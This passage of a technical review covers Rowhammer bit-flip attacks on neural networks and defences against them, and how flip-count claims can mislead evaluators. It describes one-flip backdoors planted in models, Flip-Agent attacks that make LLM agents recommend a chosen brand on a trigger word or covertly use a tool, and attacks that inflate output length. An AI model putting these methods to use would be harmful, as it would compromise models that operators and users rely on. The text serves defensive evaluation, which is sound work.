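| Defence | Attack on the weights | One code flip: rise in perplexity | Another code flip: rise in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 flips doubled perplexity | 35,831 times | 188 times |
| FaR | 6 flips to pass the same level | 35,831 times | 206 times |
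| LM-Fix | Found and repaired all 4 flips | 37,429 times | 184 times |

Both defences worked as intended on the weights and did nothing against flips in the code. The same should be true of DeepNcode and Rotated Robustness, since neither protects the program that runs the model.

Reloading the weights wouldn't help either, because the weights are intact. Even restarting the service may not remove the flip, because operating systems keep recently used program files in memory and the restarted program may receive the same altered copy.

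### A guard inside the compiled model

*BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for compiled models, developed by the same six researchers who carried out the 2023 attack. To measure how vulnerable these models are, they first flipped every bit in the code of 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the bits each reduced the classifier to guessing when flipped. About 80% of those bits made it give the same answer to most pictures.

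An ordinary checksum is a poor solution because a single flip can make the program skip the comparison. BitShield is designed to avoid this by making the checksum part of a calculation that the defence needs anyway.

The defence adds a guard that monitors how the model reaches its decisions and stops the program if the pattern looks abnormal. The program stores some of the guard's numbers in disguised form and uses a checksum of its own code to recover them. In a simplified example, the guard needs the number 40, and the checksum of the intact code is 17. The program stores 57 and subtracts the checksum to get 40. If a bit flip changes the checksum to 25, the guard gets 32 instead, so its measurements are wrong and it raises an alarm. Skipping the checksum doesn't help the attacker, because the guard can't get the right number without it.

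BitShield's tests included attacks on both code and weights by attackers who knew everything about the defence. It stopped 97.51% of attempts and increased running time by 2.47% on average. About one attempt in 40 got through, so an attacker who could try repeatedly would eventually succeed. But each detected attempt stops the program and alerts the operator, which makes repeated attempts hard to hide. An attacker who only wants to interrupt the service could exploit these stops.

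BitShield needs no retraining or special hardware, but it does need a particular kind of compiler. Its developers built it into TVM and say other compilers could adopt it without technical difficulty. They designed it for full-precision models, and Yan and colleagues say it doesn't work for quantised ones because it relies on gradients that can't be calculated there. That excludes the 8-bit models most other defences protect. *JITterFlip* reports that BitShield also doesn't cover shared libraries or the code that controls a language-model service. A defence that looks for abnormal decisions would miss a flip that only makes correct answers slower.

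### Padding the program with idle instructions

ObfusBFA hides vulnerable code the same way it hides vulnerable weights. The compiler inserts a random number of instructions that do nothing, which shifts the code after them. An attacker who has studied the public version of the program then flips the wrong bits.

Yan and colleagues first looked for sensitive points in OpenBLAS by reversing each of its 154,554 conditional jumps, the instructions that choose between two paths through a program. Only 85 of these changes lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, and another 148 made the program crash or hang. The other 99.8% had no visible effect, so a misplaced flip should usually be harmless.

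With padding, flips at the old positions no longer reduced accuracy for OpenBLAS or for models compiled with TVM. When a simulated attacker also flipped bits around those positions, more programs crashed or hung, but accuracy still didn't fall.

The accuracy figures may come from quite small samples. The undamaged ResNet-50 scored 91.7%, 87.5% and 85.0% on ImageNet in different tests of program code, but 75.8% in the same paper's tests of weights. Small samples can rule out a collapse in accuracy, but not a loss of one or two percentage points.

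Padding also seems to be a weaker defence for compiled models than for libraries. A library contains many functions that a particular model never uses, whereas almost all the code in a compiled model is there to run it. In a compiled ResNet-50 for ImageNet, BitShield found 22,008 bits that could each reduce the model to guessing, or 4.8% of the bits in its code. Yan and colleagues found only 72 vulnerable bits in theirs because they searched only conditional jumps. If 4.8% of the bits are dangerous, ten random flips have about a 39% chance of hitting at least one. Turning a chosen flip into a random one therefore protects compiled code much less than it protects weights.

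Yan and colleagues compared the two defences on a compiled ResNet-50. ObfusBFA stopped every attack and barely changed the running time, while BitShield stopped 97.9% of attacks and increased it by 8.22%. That increase is more than three times the average BitShield's developers reported, so the slowdown may depend heavily on the model or the test machine. The success rates aren't directly comparable, because ObfusBFA works only while the attacker doesn't know the new positions, whereas the BitShield tests gave the attacker full knowledge.

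The published version of ObfusBFA works on x86 processors, uses the LLVM compiler tools and relies on how Linux loads libraries. Yan and colleagues expect it to need few changes for other processors, since LLVM supports many of them and nearly all have an instruction that does nothing. They haven't shown this in tests.

The operator also needs source code, or something close to it, to rebuild a program with padding. This is available for OpenBLAS but not for some of NVIDIA's main libraries, such as cuDNN. PyTorch is open source, so padding might also protect the code that JITterFlip attacks, but the ObfusBFA tests predate that attack.

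### Portable defences or better hardware?

None of these defences is completely independent of the platform:

| Defence | What it needs | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Suitable memory and permission to turn it on | Rare errors of several bits |
| Targeted row refresh | Memory chips that include it | Access patterns the chip fails to recognise |
| Separating customers' data | Control of the system software or a whole graphics card | Attacks from within the same area |
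| Aegis | A library that can choose exits while the model runs | Program code |
| Rotated Robustness | A modified program to run the model | Program code and high-precision numbers |
| DeepNcode | A decoder that Rowhammer can't reach | The decoded weights and other program code |
| BitShield | A compiler that includes it and a full-precision model | Shared libraries and serving code |
| ObfusBFA for code | Source code and, so far, LLVM, Linux and an x86 processor | Attackers who learn the new positions |

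Portable defences are attractive mainly because people can use them without changing their hardware. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a small board without ECC, for example, can't change the memory chips but may be able to install a modified model and program. A developer can also improve software within weeks, while a vulnerable memory chip may stay in use for years. Many users have no realistic alternative to a portable defence, even if it is incomplete.

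Better hardware protects more than the weights. Attackers can also target program code and page tables, and making the weights harder to attack doesn't protect those. A model that takes 100 flips in its weights to break may still fail after one flip in the code that serves it. Memory whose bits don't flip, or that corrects every flip, would protect all three.

Existing hardware falls well short of that. Attackers have bypassed targeted row refresh in two generations of memory. *JITterFlip* also cites successful Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC, although it doesn't test its own attack on such a machine. When attackers bypass a protection built into a chip, the operator often has to wait for the next chip. Hardware defences should still come first because they cover more, but there is little reason to expect any particular version to last.

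Combining ECC with model hardening makes sense because ECC greatly reduces the number of flips an attacker can use, and hardening can raise the number needed to damage the model through its weights from one or two to dozens. A few flips may still get past ECC, and some attacks need only one. Those few flips may defeat an unhardened model but would probably fail against a hardened one.

This works only if the attacker can't use those few flips elsewhere. An operator who controls the machine would do best to turn on ECC in main memory and on the graphics card, and to keep other customers' data away from the service's code and page tables. Monitoring response times would also help, since a service that suddenly takes 100 times as long is easy to spot even when its answers are correct. Hardening the weights then protects against flips that still get through. Operators who rent their machines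 can ask the provider for ECC and memory isolation, and handle the monitoring and hardening themselves.

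## When does a higher flip count fail to mean a safer model?

A defence with a higher flip count can still be the weaker one, because researchers count flips in different ways and each count holds only for the attacker's goal, stored values and search method they tested. Operators who want to harden a model's weights still have to choose a defence mostly by comparing these counts.

### Three ways to count

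Published tests mostly use these measures:

- Flips to goal is the number of flips an attack needs to reach a stated effect, such as the 13 flips that reduced a ResNet-18 to guessing.
- Success rate at a fixed number of flips is the share of attacked inputs that get the attacker's answer after, say, 50 flips. Wang and colleagues used this measure for Aegis.
- Flips survived within a test limit is the number of flips a model takes before the damage passes a threshold, counted only up to the point where the test stops. Liu and Chen stopped at 100 flips.

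Suppose a tester attacks five pictures under each of two defences, one picture at a time, and restores the model after each attack. These invented figures give the number of flips needed to make the model misjudge each picture:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 4 | 6 | 90 | 300 | 600 |
| Defence B | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |

The better defence depends on the measure:

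| Measure | Defence A | Defence B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flips to goal | 200 | 65 | A |
| Attack success with 50 flips | 40% | 0% | B |
| Attack success with 100 flips | 60% | 100% | A |
| Average flips survived, test stopped at 100 | 60 | 65 | B |

Defence A has a high average only because two of the pictures are very hard to attack. An attacker limited to 24 flips would succeed on two pictures under A and none under B. With 80 flips, the attacker would succeed on all five under B but still only two under A. The last measure counts the 300 and the 600 as 100 each, which reverses the order given by the first. An attacker who can choose which picture to attack needs 4 flips under A and 55 under B.

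### Ten times one is ten

Many papers report the increase in flips as a multiple, for example that an attack on the defended model needs ten times as many. If the original attack took one flip, the new one takes ten, which is well below even the 24 that early defence papers treated as DeepHammer's limit. To exceed the 434 flips that Roy and colleagues made on a desktop computer, a defence would have to multiply the number of flips needed by nine if the original attack took 50, but by 435 if it took one.

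One-flip attacks became much more common in 2025. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) introduced OneFlip in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, which plants a backdoor in a full-precision model with a single bit flip. In their conference slides, they call earlier backdoor attacks infeasible because those attacks needed tens or hundreds of flips.

Quantised models, usually the harder target, are vulnerable too. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, Li et al. (2025) planted backdoors in them with one flip each. Their attack succeeded 98.9% of the time on average and didn't measurably lower average clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues cite SBFA, a 2025 attack that severely damages the language model Qwen3-14B with one flip, but they note that attacks of this kind tend to produce obvious nonsense, so users would notice.

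These attackers need to know the model well enough to choose the bit, and they need a memory cell that flips at exactly that position. *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need* describes a more demanding attack, in which the attacker takes part in training the model and releases a version prepared to fail after very few flips. As of August 2025, nobody had seen OneFlip used outside research, according to Johnivan (2025, *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*).

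An attack that needs one flip isn't always easier than one that needs 70. If the chosen bit won't flip, the attacker may have no other bit to use. Unintended flips can also spoil the attack, as happened to OneFlip on one of the memory modules that Roy and colleagues tested. The flip count can therefore overstate the danger when it is low and understate it when it is high.

### A count for one goal says little about another

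Binarisation made it much harder to ruin a model's accuracy but did little against several targeted attacks. Counts for language models also depend on the goal. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* tests three goals with the same limit of 50 flips. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the Flip-Agent attack had these success rates:

| What the attacker wants | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Recommend a chosen brand when a trigger word appears in the user's request | 92.6% |
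| Recommend it when the trigger appears in text the system handles at a later stage | 22.2% |
| Use a chosen online tool without changing the final answer | 82.1% |

The later-stage attack is harder partly because the trigger is in a much longer text. The tool attack's figure comes from a different set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable. A defender who tested only the later-stage attack would still badly underestimate the risk.

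Some attacks barely affect accuracy. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* targets mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Some experts are mainly active when an answer is about to end. When the researchers switched off fewer than four of these on average, answers became about 60 times as long, but their meaning stayed largely the same. They then suppressed such experts in four models by flipping bits in the router's weights. Customers who pay by the token would be charged for the extra text, but a test that tracks only accuracy or perplexity could miss the attack.

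### Values outside the test

Liu and Chen's tests leave out the scale factors, the word embeddings, the normalisation weights and the defence's own data, each of which gives an attacker a different advantage.

In Liu and Chen's models, each output of a layer has its own 32-bit scale factor. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and one of its scale factors is 0.01. Flipping the highest exponent bit of that factor multiplies all 4,096 weights for that output by about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

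A word embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. A flip in the embedding of a rare word affects only texts that contain the word, so an attacker could use the word as a trigger. Liu and Chen cite TrojBits, an attack on embeddings, and possible defences such as rearranging the embeddings in memory.

Normalisation weights multiply each position in the activations by its own fixed factor. Rotation can't protect them, because the order of scaling and rotating affects the result. For example, with activations (1, 0) and normalisation weights 2 and 1, scaling gives (2, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41). Rotating first gives (0.71, 0.71), which scaling turns into (1.41, 0.71).

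Rotated Robustness also stores a sign, +1 or −1, for each position as an 8-bit integer. Flipping the top bit of +1 gives −127. If the program multiplies the activation by the stored number, a single flip would recreate the kind of very large activation the rotation was meant to remove. Liu and Chen don't claim that the method withstands such flips.

The excluded values can be a substantial part of the model. The number of random flips in Liu and Chen's tests implies that the tests covered about 6.5 billion of the roughly 7.6 billion weights in Qwen2.5-7B. The word embeddings and the output layer together contain about as many weights as are missing, so the tests probably left out the output layer too. BitHydra, the attack that makes answers excessively long, changes only that layer.

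### The search may have missed a better attack

A flip count found by searching is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and Liu and Chen's results show how far off it can be. Their gradient-based search needed at least two flips to push any of the eight undefended models past a perplexity of 100. Yet in three of those models, they knew of a single flip that did far more damage. In Llama-2-7B, for example, it raised perplexity from about 5 to 21,800.

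The search probably missed these bits because it uses gradients to decide which flips to try. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a weight, but flipping the sign bit changes the weight greatly. Flipping a bit can therefore do severe damage even if its weight has an ordinary gradient.

The choice of search method can matter more than the defence. With 50 flips on six undefended models, the full version of Flip-Agent succeeded between 92.6% and 99.2% of the time, while a version that chose bits only by gradient size succeeded between 5.6% and 29.6% of the time. A defender who used only the simpler search might have concluded that these models were fairly safe.

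Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for vulnerable bits without gradients in *Invisible Hands*. They first find the layer that most changes the spread of the activations. They then rank that layer's weights by each weight's size multiplied by the strength of the activations it receives, and try flipping the top bit of the highest-ranked ones. They do this on a public model with the same architecture, without using the victim's weights or data. They report that the same positions remain vulnerable after fine-tuning.

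By their estimate, computing gradients for Llama-3-8B takes about 68 GB of memory, and their method needs an eighth to a tenth of the memory that gradient-based attacks use. A defender can therefore run it as a second test without needing much memory. The method also weakens any defence that relies on keeping fine-tuned weights secret.

### Blocking the best bits

If a model has only a few dangerous bits, a defender could protect just those. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* tests this defence with an unrealistically well-informed defender, who knows exactly which bits Flip-Agent ranks as most critical and can make them impossible to flip. The table gives the attack's success rate when a trigger word appears in the user's request.

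| Model | No bits blocked | 50 blocked | 75 blocked | 100 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| AgentLM-7B | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 95.2% |
| AgentLM-13B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 90.5% |

Blocking 100 bits lowered the attack's success rate by only two to five percentage points. The reported variation between repeated runs was less than 5%, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Yao and colleagues had similarly found that an attack on image classifiers remained effective after they excluded ten successive sets of bits.

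This defence would have looked perfect if the researchers had only replayed the original flips, because the attacker could no longer make them. Replaying flips is a common way to test defences. For example, *SANAI* (2026) describes a defence that hides error-correcting data inside the weights. In one test, its researchers flipped the same bits in a protected and an unprotected model, and the attack almost always failed on the protected one. This shows that the correction works on those flips, but it doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need after searching the protected model for bits to flip.

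*SANAI* also reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept a perplexity of 8.32 at a random error rate of 8%, compared with about a million without protection. But an attacker could defeat the protection with far fewer flips by concentrating them in one group of bits, because error correction can repair only a limited number in each group.

### What a proof can guarantee

DeepNcode's proven minimum of three or four flips applies to each 8-bit weight the attacker changes, but the proof doesn't cover how many weights an attack must change. If changing one is enough, the guarantee for the whole attack is only three or four flips.

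Formal verification checks mathematically whether any flip within a stated limit could change the model's answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present BFAVerifier in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* and describe it as the first tool to do this for bit flips. It covers every weight and bias for all inputs in a chosen region, such as every slightly altered version of one picture.

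For each weight, BFAVerifier first uses the whole range between the lowest and highest values that one flip can produce. An 8-bit weight of 5 can become −123, 1, 4, 7, 13, 21, 37 or 69, so its range is −123 to 69. Suppose this weight is in the last layer, has a scale of 0.01 and multiplies an activation between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the other weights always give the correct class a lead of at least 1.5 over its rivals. The altered weight can reduce that lead by at most 1.23, so no single flip in it can change the answer.

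If the guaranteed lead were only 1.0, this check would fail. In larger calculations, a failed check can be a false alarm, because the range includes values that no flip can produce and the estimates grow less precise with each layer. BFAVerifier therefore passes the unresolved weights to a slower, exact method, which either proves them safe or finds a flip that works.

Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and an aircraft collision-avoidance task. They allowed one to four flips and proved most of the networks safe on the inputs tested. By default, they assume that all the flips fall in one parameter (a weight or bias). A proof therefore shows only that an attacker who makes no more than the allowed number of flips in any one parameter must change at least two parameters to succeed, which could take just two flips.

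They justify this default by saying that tools such as DeepHammer can typically make only one flip. That doesn't fit the results of Yao and colleagues, whose DeepHammer attacks took between 2 and 24 flips, depending on the model.

Proving that a model withstands flips in more weights quickly becomes impractical. A ResNet-18 with 93 million weight bits has 93 million possible one-flip attacks, but about 4 quadrillion ways to flip one bit in each of two weights. BFAVerifier doesn't have to check each case separately, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow.

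The two kinds of proof could be combined. If a verifier showed that changing any one weight to any value was harmless, and a code made each change require at least three flips, an attacker would have to change at least two weights, which would take at least six flips. Attackers have made far more flips than that on real hardware. For now, claims that a model withstands dozens or hundreds of chosen flips are based on searches rather than proofs.

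### A warning from adversarial examples

Many promising defences have failed against another kind of attack, adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as pictures, with small changes that make a model misclassify them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined and found that most gave no extra protection.

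Researchers had already tested almost all the defences against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks were often poorly adapted. Some researchers had taken an attack that beat an earlier defence and reused it without adjusting it to the new one. Others had designed the attack to optimise a quantity that didn't reliably lead to success. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were simpler and used only known techniques.

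Researchers testing bit-flip defences could easily make some of the same mistakes. One of the thirteen defences disrupted the gradients, so gradient-based attacks performed badly even though the model was still vulnerable. DeepNcode could have a similar effect on an ordinary search, because a weight's gradient doesn't show which codewords are only a few flips away. An attack on a defence that makes random choices, such as Aegis, should aim for the best average result over many draws. In Aegis's own tests, knowing about the defence more than doubled the attacks' average success rate, and a better-designed attack might do better still.

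The comparison with altered images is imperfect, because an image attacker can freely change thousands of pixels, while a bit-flip attacker can flip only bits stored in the weak cells of a particular memory chip. A bit-flip defence can therefore work even if a better attack exists, as long as that attack needs more flips than the attacker can make on that machine. But researchers can't establish this by testing the defence against an attack designed for a different one.

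### What a convincing evaluation would include

These tests would make a claimed increase in flips much easier to trust:

1. Measure the success rate at every number of flips from one to several hundred, with and without the defence. Report the easiest successful attack as well as the average.
2. Test several goals, including ruined accuracy, a backdoor, one chosen wrong answer and, for language models, endless output and misuse of tools.
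3. Allow flips in every stored value that affects the answer, including scale factors, embeddings, normalisation weights and the defence's own data. If the machine protects some of these, say how.
4. Run at least two different kinds of search on the defended model itself, and add an attack designed for that particular defence. Try any known one-flip failures separately, since a search may miss them.
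5. After each successful attack, block the bits it used and search again. If the number of flips hardly rises, the model has many other weak points.
6. Carry out the strongest attacks on several real memory modules, and record the time, the number of pages hammered and the unintended flips.
7. Report any proven minimum separately from the numbers found by searching, together with the inputs and stored values it covers.
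8. Publish the code and let researchers who didn't develop the defence try to break it. Tramèr and colleagues had the source code of all thirteen defences, and studying it helped them find weaknesses that the original tests had missed.
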